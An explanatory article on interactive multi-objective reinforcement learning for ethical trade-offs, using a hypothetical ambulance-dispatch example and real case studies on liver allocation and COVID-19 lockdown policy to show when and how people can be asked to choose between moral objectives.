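# Letting people decide ethical trade-offs through interactive multi-objective decision support

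## How an agent can have several moral objectives, and when people can be asked

Multi-objective decision support is a family of methods for making choices when aims conflict. A computer works out which combinations of results are possible, and people decide which combination they want. Planners apply these methods to reservoirs, forests and power generation. More recently, researchers have turned to software agents that act on moral aims, such as saving lives or treating the districts of a city fairly. Such an agent usually cannot fully achieve every aim, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The methods differ mainly in who decides and when they are asked.

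### Rewards, policies and value vectors

These agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run.

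A hypothetical ambulance service might use such an agent to dispatch its vehicles. The state is the position of every ambulance, which ones are free, and which calls are still waiting. An action sends an ambulance to a call or moves an idle one to another station. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers would have to reward each action with a single number. But this service has two objectives, saving lives and covering the worst-served district well, and multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each. Reaching a cardiac arrest in time might earn (1, 0), while parking an idle ambulance in a remote suburb might earn (0, 1).

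Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the standard formal version, the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1), and a reward function that returns a list of numbers, one per objective. The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is the list of its expected scores:

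$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_{1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_{2} + \gamma^{2}\,\mathbf{r}_{3} + \dots\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{1}$ is the list of rewards received at the first step, $\mathbf{r}_{2}$ the list at the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the starting states and all the ways events could turn out while the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The formula differs from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning only in that $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are lists instead of single numbers. Current work keeps this definition almost unchanged. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses it for robot-style control problems, and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective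 Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses it for trucks that must trade safety against time and energy.

Suppose the ambulance service has four candidate policies, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 10.

| Policy | What it does | Lives saved | Cover for the worst-served district |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps nearly all vehicles in the dense centre, where most calls arise | 9 | 2 |
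| B | Splits the fleet between the centre and the outskirts | 5 | 5 |
| C | Stations most vehicles in the outlying districts | 2 | 9 |
| D | Splits the fleet like B, but moves idle vehicles about needlessly | 4 | 4 |

These scores are averages, so a 5 for cover could mean middling cover every day, or excellent cover on some days and none on others. Hayes and colleagues therefore separate two ways of judging a policy. The first is to judge its average result, which suits a service that runs every day. The second is to judge each possible result and then average the judgements, which suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Unless the judgement is a plain weighted sum, the best policy can differ between the two.

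### Dominance, weights and utility functions

B scores higher than D on both objectives. People may disagree about how much lives matter compared with cover, but as long as they want more of each, none of them has a reason to pick D. In the field's terms, B Pareto-dominates D. The exact condition is that one policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}) \wedge (\exists i: V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'})$$

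None of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from B to A gains four points on lives and loses three on cover, and moving from B to C does the reverse. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, which here is A, B and C. A computer can discard D without consulting anybody, but it cannot rank the other three, because the ranking depends on how much each objective matters.

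The simplest way to supply that information is with weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1 and set how much each objective counts in the total. Weights of 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for cover give A a total of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, against 5.0 for B and 4.1 for C. Using these weights commits the service to treating one point on lives as worth two and a third points on cover. The convex coverage set consists of the options on the Pareto front that have the highest total under some choice of weights. In this example it contains A and C but not B.

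Weights are practical because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so designers can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and then use any ordinary learning algorithm. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner weights speed at 0.1, saving money at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. At a speed bump, braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the combined reward favours braking.

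A utility function is any rule that turns a value vector into a single number expressing how much a person likes it, and a weighted sum is only one kind. Someone who judges the ambulance service by whichever score is lower would give A and C a 2 and B a 5, and would choose B. With this rule, the agent can't take the shortcut of scoring each reward separately and adding the results. The rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each worth 0 by their lower score, but together they make (1, 1), which is worth 1. The agent therefore has to take the accumulated scores into account as it learns, which is harder.

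### The case for a single number

Some researchers doubt that any of these methods are necessary. Their position goes back to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. He called this the reward hypothesis. On this view, the ambulance service has two aims, but a competent designer can combine them into one reward before training starts.

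Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, reply that folding several objectives into one reward can fail at either of two steps: choosing a utility function, and constructing a single-reward problem whose expected total matches it. The first step may be impossible at training time because the weights do not exist yet, as when a transport system's pollution costs depend on a permit price that changes daily. People may also be unable to choose the weights, as when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view and nobody can say what the view is worth. The second step can fail even when everyone's preferences are known, because rules like the lower-score rule cannot be split into rewards for each step.

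The example of the view is the hardest to defend, and Roijers and colleagues concede that one could price the view by how much nearby house prices fall. They reply that pricing forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. If this mainly psychological claim is right, a service that asks its council for weights gets a worse answer than one that shows the council A, B and C.

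Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to other people. In practice an engineer guesses at a reward, trains the agent, dislikes the result and adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer has then settled a trade-off for somebody else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir, after seeing only the few policies that the guesses happened to produce. A single number also makes it hard to explain the agent's choices afterwards. A robot's owner learns little from hearing that swerving away from a vase would have lowered the value by 3.451 units, but could disagree with the robot's choice if told that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point.

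None of this refutes the reward hypothesis for cases where someone knows the weights and a weighted sum expresses what they want, because a single reward is enough there.

### Three moments for asking, and who answers

The decision-maker is the person or body whose preferences settle the trade-off. Preference elicitation is the process of finding out those preferences by asking questions, each of which is called a query. In the optimisation literature, elicitation can be a priori (before the computation), interactive (while it runs) or a posteriori (after it has finished).

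Suppose the city council announces weights of 0.7 and 0.3 before any training. The agent learns from the combined reward and arrives at A. Nobody has to compute the other policies, which is the main appeal of asking a priori. According to *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches* (2022), a tutorial on multi-criteria decision making, the approach is also highly error-prone, since people answer before they know what is achievable and slight deviations in their answers can lead to entirely different solutions. In the ambulance example, weights of 0.51 for lives and 0.49 for cover select A, while weights of 0.49 and 0.51 select C, and few councillors could know their own priorities that precisely.

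When people are asked a posteriori, the agent computes the Pareto front first, and the council then picks one of (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences at the time of choosing, which favours showing them real options. The agent has to compute the whole front, though, and people then have to read through it. Osika and colleagues estimate that a problem with five objectives has on the order of hundreds of solutions, of which the decision-maker usually wants one.

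The interactive approach tries to avoid both guessing people's weights blindly and giving them a long list of options. Partway through learning, the agent might ask the council whether it prefers (9, 2) or (5, 5), then use the answer to estimate the council's weights and focus on the promising part of the front. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), a paper on trading data privacy against accuracy, argues that exploring a whole front to pick one point wastes effort. Some interactive methods complete a full computation, ask, and start again if the person is dissatisfied. Others ask at intervals during a single run, which saves computation and lets people see where their answers lead. However, early queries in a single run may concern half-trained policies, and a preference between two of those may not carry over to the finished versions.

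When people are asked limits who can be asked. For Osika and colleagues, the decision-maker may be one mandated person, a committee of stakeholders or a political body such as a city council. Hayes and colleagues add the commuter planning a journey and the operators of a wind farm. In the ambulance service, the candidates include the dispatcher on shift (a user), an emergency physician (an expert), the head of the health authority (an official) and the residents (a public). A dispatcher can answer a dozen queries in an afternoon. Residents could not do that by referendum, but they could vote once on a finished set of policies. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe such a vote and note that it is slow and has the known defects of voting systems. They are also wary of the alternative, writing a single utility function for everybody in advance,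 because it may well represent average preferences and neglect minorities.

### From factory planning to AI alignment

The idea of asking people during a computation is older than multi-objective reinforcement learning and comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. In their *Short MCDM History*, Steuer and Zionts trace one root to 1955, when Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson published the essentials of goal programming. A planner using it sets a target for each objective, and the algorithm finds the feasible plan that comes closest to the targets. The original method gave the planner no way to revise the targets after seeing the plan.

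Teletypes connected to mainframe computers made a dialogue practical in the early 1970s. Köksalan, Wallenius and Zionts (2011) list three methods from that decade as important, which differ in what people have to judge. The STEP method (1971) finds the best possible value of each objective taken alone and computes the feasible plan closest to that unattainable ideal. The decision-maker then says which objectives they would allow to get worse, and by how much. In the method of Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972), the decision-maker states how much one objective would have to change to exactly make up for a change in another. Zionts and Wallenius (1976) asked only whether the person liked particular trade-offs, and adjusted the weights to fit the replies. Tests on people began almost at once. In the mid-1970s experiment reported in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion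 Optimization*, business students and managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company, using the first two methods and simple trial and error.

Work on learning agents came later. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) opens with Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so it guards both and starves. The paper's solution is to rank the objectives, so that the ass first secures enough food to live and only then minimises thefts. The designer fixes this ranking beforehand, which makes it the strictest form of a priori preference.

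Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) first made the link to human values explicit in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examined the existing ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for keeping AI systems beneficial, which differ widely but all require decisions that take account of several, potentially conflicting factors. They accepted that each framework can be written as a utility function, but denied that the usual method, maximising the expected value of a single utility, supports such decisions well enough. They proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later argued in "Reward is Enough" that reward maximisation could underpin all intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed the assumption that such a reward can be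 a single number.

The 2018 argument, if sound, is a reason to keep moral objectives separate inside the machine, but it is not by itself a reason to let people decide the trade-off, since a designer can fix a non-linear rule in advance just as easily as a set of weights. Researchers who agree that the objectives should stay separate still disagree about which trade-offs people should decide and when. People could be asked after learning, during it, only in dilemmas where no available action is good enough on every moral objective, or once at the start. Researchers also disagree about how much effort, delay and error is acceptable in order to ask people.

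## Choosing after the trade-offs have been computed

Researchers who want people to choose after the options have been computed start by objecting to engineers tuning a single reward by hand. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections. The most important for moral trade-offs is that hand-tuning keeps the people who ought to decide from making an informed choice.

### The objections to tuning one reward

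Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer might attach a large penalty to a flood, a reward to the power produced, and a penalty to each period in which farmers get too little water. In choosing these numbers, the engineer assumes how much the government minds a flood compared with a failed harvest. The engineer also has to guess what outcomes the numbers will produce. Doubling the reward for power may not double the power produced, because outcomes do not change in proportion to rewards. A government that set the numbers itself would have to guess too. Hayes and colleagues conclude that, at least for important decisions, choosing the numbers is "not a responsibility that can be left to AI engineers".

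The tuning also explores only some of the possible policies, so it may stop at an acceptable one and miss a far better one. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a coupling that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier team combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team compared the policies that several different utility functions produced, and some were better than the original. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that an acceptable result is weak evidence that no better policy exists.

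Separate scores also make it easier to locate a disagreement. The owner of the robot that broke the vase can tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a factual error, or gave the dog too much weight, which is a disagreement about values. Some preferences do not fit into an additive reward, and many people may find it unacceptable to merge moral considerations with economic ones. If people change their minds, a city that has stored several policies can switch to another after an election, whereas it would have to retrain a single-reward agent.

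Only some of these objections support asking people after learning. A designer who keeps the scores separate and fixes a non-linear rule in advance avoids the trouble with explanations and with preferences that no sum can express. Blind search, misplaced authority and people changing their minds are harder to deal with without a range of finished policies to look at. When tuning, the engineer could show the council every attempt, which would let the right people make the judgement, but they would see one policy at a time and each would need a full training run. Hayes and colleagues add that research papers typically leave out the computation used in these repeated attempts, so a multi-objective method may need less overall, though they do not measure this.

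### From objectives to a running policy

The ambulance service would first set its objectives and build a simulator of calls and traffic for the agent to practise in. It would then write down what it already knows about the council's preferences and which kinds of policy the council would accept. The council might, for instance, refuse any policy that dispatches ambulances at random. Hayes and colleagues put this step before the computation because it determines which policies the agent has to find. The agent then learns the policies, and the computer discards D because it is dominated. The council receives A, B and C with their scores and picks one, and the service runs it. Three options fit on one page, but a longer list would need some method of narrowing it down.

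Running the chosen policy is simple if the computer has stored it in full. Some algorithms store only the achievable scores, so the system must work out at every step which action keeps the chosen scores within reach. This is a hard combinatorial problem when chance affects what happens next.

The set that the agent has to find is called a coverage set. It contains a best option for everyone whose preferences it might have to serve:

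$$\forall u \in \mathcal{U}\;\; \exists \pi \in CS\;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\;\; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of utility functions that the council might have. The size of the coverage set depends on $\mathcal{U}$. If the service knows only that the council wants more of each objective, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every utility function that rises with each score, and the agent needs the whole Pareto front. If the service knows that the council adds up weighted scores, the convex coverage set is enough. Such knowledge is realistic when the objectives are goods with market prices, but much less so when they are lives and fairness between districts.

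### Why no weights select the balanced policy

Let $w$ be the weight on lives saved, so that cover has the weight $1-w$. The weighted totals are:

- A: $9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w$
- B: $5w + 5(1-w) = 5$
- C: $2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w$

A and C both total 5.5 at $w = 0.5$. A's total rises above 5.5 when lives get more weight, and C's does when they get less. One of them therefore always totals at least 5.5, while B totals 5 whatever the weights.

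Now suppose the service gives the council a slider for the weight instead of a list. As a councillor moves it from cover towards lives, the screen shows C until the halfway point and then jumps to A. B is the best policy for anyone who judges the service by the lower of its two scores, but the councillor never sees it and may reasonably conclude that no compromise exists.

B loses because it lies below the straight line between A and C on a graph of the two scores. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and weights between 3/7 and 4/7 would select it. Adjusting the slider more finely cannot select the real B, because a weighted sum never ranks an option below that line first.

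### Averages and single days

The council could also run A on even days and C on odd days. Lives would average (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5 and cover would average (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. That beats B on both scores, so a council that accepts alternation and cares only about long-run averages has no reason to choose B.

No single day is balanced, however. Someone in an outlying district whose heart stops on an even day gets the cover of policy A, and yesterday's excellent cover is no help. Whether this matters depends on whether the council judges the average result or each day's result. With $\mathbf{R}$ as the list of scores on one day, the two quantities are:

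$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

The council that judges by the lower score can reverse its choice without changing its values, depending on whether it judges average scores or each day's scores. Suppose that each policy delivers its listed scores every day. If the council judges the averages, alternation gets 5.5 and B gets 5, so it chooses alternation. If it judges each day, alternation gets 2 every day and B still gets 5, so it chooses B.

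The policies the agent must compute therefore depend on how the council judges them. If averages matter and the council accepts mixtures, the agent needs only A and C, because mixing policies from the convex coverage set can match or beat anything on the Pareto front. If the council insists on one fixed policy, the agent needs B as well. Mixtures can be unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that nobody should consider a reservoir policy that might randomly open the gates and flood a town. If single days matter, even the full Pareto front may be inadequate, because a value vector contains only averages.

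| What the service knows about the council | What the agent has to compute |
|---|---|
| It adds up weighted scores | A and C |
| It wants more of each score, judges averages and accepts alternation | A and C, to be mixed as needed |
| It wants more of each score, judges averages and wants one fixed policy | A, B and C |
| It judges each day separately by a non-linear rule | Policies compared by their whole spread of daily results |

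Hayes and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for the last case. Röpke's doctoral thesis, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), treats the Pareto front as a solution for only certain decision-makers and develops alternative sets based on comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

### An algorithm that finds the balanced policy

Policies like B make the full front difficult to compute. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, which repeatedly searches for a policy that beats a given target on every objective and uses each result to rule out part of the remaining space.

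In the ambulance example, the algorithm first trains for each objective alone. This yields policy A, which scores 9 for lives, and policy C, which scores 9 for cover. It also finds that the worst score on each objective is 2. Every possible trade-off therefore lies in a box with corners at (2, 2) and (9, 9). An undiscovered policy might still score as high as (9, 9), 7 points better than A on cover.

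In the first round, the target is (2, 2). The agent learns a policy that maximises the following score, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the policy's value vector and $\mathbf{r}$ is the target:

$$s_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{v}) = \min_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j) + \rho \sum_j \lambda_j (v_j - r_j)$$

The $\lambda_j$ put the objectives on a common scale, and $\rho$ is a small number that breaks ties. If we set $\rho$ to zero and leave out the scale, which is the same for both objectives here, the score is the smaller of the two improvements over the target. A improves lives by 7 and cover by 0, so it scores 0, as does C. D scores 2 and B scores 3, so the search returns B, which no weighted sum could select.

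This result rules out a large part of the box, because the search would have returned any policy that beat (5, 5) on both scores. Any undiscovered policy must therefore score at most 5 on lives or at most 5 on cover, so the upper limits are (5, 9) and (9, 5). Each limit is 3 points from a policy the algorithm has already found. The remaining targets are (5, 2) and (2, 5). At (5, 2), the algorithm searches for a policy that scores more than 5 on lives and more than 2 on cover. The best available score is 0, so no such policy exists and the algorithm closes that region. The same happens at (2, 5).

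| Round | Target to beat | Policy found | Largest possible shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | A and C | 7 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | B | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | None | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | None | 0 |

The last column shows the method's distinguishing feature. At every stage, the algorithm has an upper bound on how far the nearest option found could fall short of any missing one on any objective. A service that could tolerate a shortfall of 3 points could stop after one round. Röpke and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any tolerance above zero in a finite number of rounds.

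The proof assumes that every search succeeds whenever a suitable policy exists. Neural networks do not guarantee this, so the algorithm corrects earlier results when later ones contradict them. Röpke and colleagues tested it on deterministic policies, which do not choose at random, because people often prefer them for safety and accountability. They gave the policies a memory of the rewards collected so far, so that a delivery robot, for example, can deliver after each collection instead of always collecting or always delivering. The search problem for such policies is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

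The experiments compared existing algorithms with three versions of the new one, each using a different learning method. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel, some of the best trade-offs are in B's position. Two methods based on weights missed trade-offs by an average of 5.2 and 28.6 points, while two versions of the new algorithm recovered the complete front and the third missed by 0.2. In a mining task where weights can cover the front, the weight-based methods did slightly better, with errors of 0.42 against 0.54 to 1.11. The new algorithm also tended to need more training, since it learns one policy per round. Its advantage is clearest when nobody knows the shape of the front beforehand, as is usual with a new moral trade-off.

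### Livers in the United States

When a donor liver becomes available, a transplant system has to decide how far it may travel. Wider sharing lets the sickest patients receive livers wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated these effects in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, using US records of waiting lists and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. They tried seven kinds of distribution scheme, each with adjustable settings, and averaged 20 simulation runs for every setting. They recorded deaths, transplants, journey times and distances, and the share of livers that went by air. They also recorded how sick patients typically were when they received a liver, and how much this varied between regions. A large variation means that patients in some places have to become much sicker than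 others before receiving one.

One of the schemes shows how a moral trade-off can end up in a single setting. It ranks most candidates by

$$\text{score} = \text{medical urgency} - \lambda \times \text{distance to the donor hospital}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only urgency counts, so livers go to the sickest patients anywhere in the country. At $\lambda = 0.02$ points per nautical mile, a patient 500 nautical miles away must be 10 points more urgent than a patient at the donor hospital to rank equally. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated many values of $\lambda$ rather than picking one, alongside the 11-district policy then in force and several proposals from other groups.

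*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) reports that the result was hundreds of configurations, which the researchers plotted as trade-off curves. The curves showed which policies were dominated, and the policy community chose among the rest. They chose between rules and did not decide about individual patients, since each rule ranks candidates automatically once its settings are fixed. The US transplant network has since been revising its rules for all deceased-donor organs, including lungs, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a framework for exploring the efficient options for that revision.

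The liver study shows that researchers can produce such a menu for a real national system. It tested only the policies, so it provides no evidence on how well a committee would choose from the menu. It also shows that some improvements require no trade-off. The team had developed another way of predicting which patients were likely to die or become too ill for a transplant. Under the 11-district policy, allocating livers by this prediction reduced simulated deaths by an average of 418 a year, a gain that a committee would have missed if it had only debated how far livers should travel.

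### Leaving lockdown

When Belgium began to lift its first COVID-19 lockdown on 4 May 2020, officials had to balance the danger of a new wave against the burden of restrictions. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, trained an agent on an epidemic model that other researchers had fitted to Belgian data. In each simulated week until the end of August, the agent set what fraction of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow. Its two objectives were to keep hospital admissions low and to limit lost social contacts. A single neural network covers the whole Pareto front. The decision-maker picks a target score for each objective, and the network selects actions that lead towards those targets.

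Reymond and colleagues compared the learned policies with 100 policies that each kept restrictions at one fixed level. The learned policies dominated almost all of the fixed ones, and some of the compromises led to over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. That figure measures the benefit of adjusting restrictions over time, not an improvement on what Belgium did, since no government was likely to hold one level for four months. At the extreme of the front, concentrating on hospital admissions alone meant that each person lost more than a thousand social contacts over the period.

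Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed a tool for officials to use during an epidemic. They tested it in simulations based on six Chinese cities, with infections and lost economic output as the objectives. The tool updates its estimates as cases come in and recommends an action every week. Officials see a forecast with a range of uncertainty for each policy on offer. The sample display for Beijing on 10 February 2020 included suppression, mitigation and a policy close to periodic lockdown. Wan and colleagues regard the final choice as arguably beyond data-driven methods and suggest that a committee or citizens discuss the options or vote on them. However, the tool generates the options by running through a list of weights, so it would never offer a policy in B's position. The researchers consider a representative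 list sufficient because officials only have to choose the next action from a few levels.

### Decisions that come before the menu

In the Belgian study, some policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Infections climbed towards the end of August, but hospital admissions follow infections with a delay, and the simulation stopped before most of them occurred, so these policies scored well on admissions. The agent had also learned policies with similar scores but without this flaw, and a minister who looked only at the scores could not have told them apart. Reymond and colleagues conclude that experts need to interpret such results carefully. Under the a posteriori view, people therefore need to see each policy's behaviour as well as its scores.

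The choice of objectives raises a similar difficulty. The Belgian study counts every lost contact equally, whether it was a business meeting or a last visit to a dying parent. Wan and colleagues estimate economic loss from the fall in people's movements, which they admit is a simple proxy. For liver allocation, Bertsimas and colleagues measured fairness by differences in how sick patients were at transplant. In *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2022) used the ratio of available livers to patients at each transplant centre and tried to raise the lowest ratio. A policy that is efficient by one of these measures may be dominated under the other, so choosing from either set of policies means accepting its definition of fairness. Similarly, redrawing the ambulance service's district boundaries would change the cover scores of all four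 policies.

Hayes and colleagues partly address this by letting people review the results and revise the objectives. In their example, a traffic system treats a city's pollution as one objective. A map shows high levels around a school, so the city adds a separate objective for sensitive places and computes the options again. This only works for harms that somebody notices. Engineers have less power than they do with hand-tuning, but they still have a good deal, because they usually build the simulator and turn words like "fairness" into numbers. Proponents can fairly reply that a council is better able to argue about a definition of fairness than about a reward of 0.3.

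The other limit is cost. For Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, the greatest number of rounds is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

where $d$ is the number of objectives and $k_j$ is the range of scores on objective $j$ divided by the tolerance, rounded up. With scores from 2 to 9 and a tolerance of 1 point, every $k_j$ is 7. Two objectives need at most 13 rounds, three need 127 and five need 9,031, and each round involves learning a policy. These are worst cases, but the growth is exponential. Much of the effort may also go on options that nobody wants. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since a computer that compares scores objective by objective has no means of telling that the choice is easy.

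For this reason, Hayes and colleagues recommend using whatever people already know about their preferences to reduce the set before computing it. A council that would never accept a cover score below 4 could say so at the start, and the agent would not need to learn A, the policy that saves the most lives. But the council would then have ruled out A without seeing how many lives it saves.

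## Asking people while the agent learns

The council could narrow the options as training goes on, instead of ruling out policy A without seeing it. The agent trains for a while, someone answers a question about what it has learned so far, and the answer influences what it trains for next.

### The case for asking early

As noted earlier, it is hard to state preferences before seeing any options. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method called PBMORL, treats this as a reason to ask people for their preferences during training.

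Computing the whole Pareto front avoids that difficulty, but much of the effort goes into policies that nobody will use. A council that cares mostly about cover gains little from hours spent improving A and would rather have better versions of C. Li and Guo (2024), in an earlier preprint with the same title, add that the unwanted policies bring irrelevant information into the decision, and an agent with limited training time may not cover the entire front adequately. According to *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, existing methods for learning policies that people can read and understand collect feedback only after training, when it can no longer affect which policies the agent finds.

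However, an interactive run normally ends with one policy or a cluster of similar ones, so the agent may have to train again if the council's priorities change.

One design described by Hayes and colleagues reduces this problem. The user sets a target score for each objective, and the agent mixes a few basic policies to bring the average result as close as possible to the target. The user sees what the basic policies achieve and can change the target at any time. If the council asked for (7, 6), the nearest mixture would run A on four days out of seven and C on the other three, averaging (6, 5). The council could then revise its request without new training, but it would have to accept alternating between two very different services.

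### How one answer changes the agent's beliefs

Most interactive methods ask for comparisons instead of targets, and repeat the same loop:

1. The agent trains on the combined reward that its current estimate of the weights implies.
2. The system picks two behaviours and shows them to the decision-maker.
3. The decision-maker says which one they prefer.
4. The system shifts its beliefs towards the weights that make this answer likely.
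5. The agent goes back to training with the new estimate.

The two behaviours are often recordings of single attempts, called trajectories, but the ambulance example is simpler if the council compares whole policies.

Step 4 needs a rule that connects weights to answers. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let $w$ be the weight on lives saved, as before, and let $U_w(X)$ be the weighted total of policy $X$. The model gives the probability that someone with weight $w$ prefers $X$ to $Y$:

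$$P(X \succ Y \mid w) = \frac{e^{U_w(X)}}{e^{U_w(X)} + e^{U_w(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_w(X) - U_w(Y))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the totals. It is 0.5 for a gap of 0, about 0.73 for a gap of 1 and about 0.95 for a gap of 3. People can therefore make mistakes, but rarely when one option is much better by their own standards.

Suppose the system considers only two values for the council's weight on lives, 0.2 and 0.8, and treats them as equally likely. It asks the council to compare A with C, and the council prefers C.

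| Weight on lives | Total for A | Total for C | Probability of preferring C | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 0.985 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each belief by the probability of the observed answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.985}{0.5 \times 0.985 + 0.5 \times 0.015} = 0.985$$

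The belief-weighted average of the two weights falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. At 0.5, A and C had equal totals, so the agent had no reason to favour either. At 0.21, C's total is much higher, so the agent now trains towards policies like C. Real systems work on the same principle, but they spread their belief over a continuous range of weights and combine many answers by multiplying their probabilities.

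### Why the scale of the scores matters

Suppose we divide all the scores by ten, so that A becomes (0.9, 0.2) and C becomes (0.2, 0.9). The policies and the council's opinions don't change, but at a weight of 0.2 the gap between C and A shrinks from 4.2 to 0.42, and the probability of preferring C drops to about 0.60. The same answer now moves the belief in 0.2 from 0.5 to only 0.60. The council would have to give that answer ten times to have the same effect as one answer on the original scale.

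The opposite error is more dangerous. If the scores ran from 0 to 100, the gap would be 42, and the model would give a mistaken answer almost no probability. If a councillor with a weight of 0.8 pressed the wrong button once, the model would all but rule out the correct weight. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) describe a system that learns from demonstrations and comparisons. They warn that a single query could remove a large part of the range of possible weights, because the weights have an upper limit but the rewards do not.

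Their remedy is to normalise the rewards by dividing each objective's reward by the total that a policy trained for that objective alone can collect. For the ambulance service, this would mean dividing lives by A's score of 9 and cover by C's score of 9. The council's answer would then move the belief in 0.2 to about 0.61. Normalising also stops an objective from dominating the combined total just because of the units used to measure it.

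Normalising the rewards does not establish how reliable the council is. A larger scale amounts to trusting each answer more, so whoever normalises the rewards is assuming, on the council's behalf, how often its members answer against their own preferences.

### Answers that no weights can explain

The formula also assumes that the council adds up weighted scores. A council that instead judges the service by its lower score would prefer B to both A and C. No weights put B first, so the model has to treat at least one of these sincere answers as a probable mistake. If all weights were equally likely at the start, the model's best estimate is 0.5, where A and C tie ahead of B. The agent then trains towards one of the two policies the council has just rejected, and more answers of the same kind only strengthen that estimate.

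The formula also assumes that people always have a preference. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out that systems commonly discard a comparison when the person declines to choose, as if the person had failed. They argue that refusing can be rational and informative, because it shows where the objectives conflict. In their model, a person can prefer either option, call the two equally good or call them incomparable. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between the options become more uneven across objectives. It is therefore a likely answer for A and C, which differ by +7 on lives and −7 on cover, but not for B and D, which differ by +1 on both.

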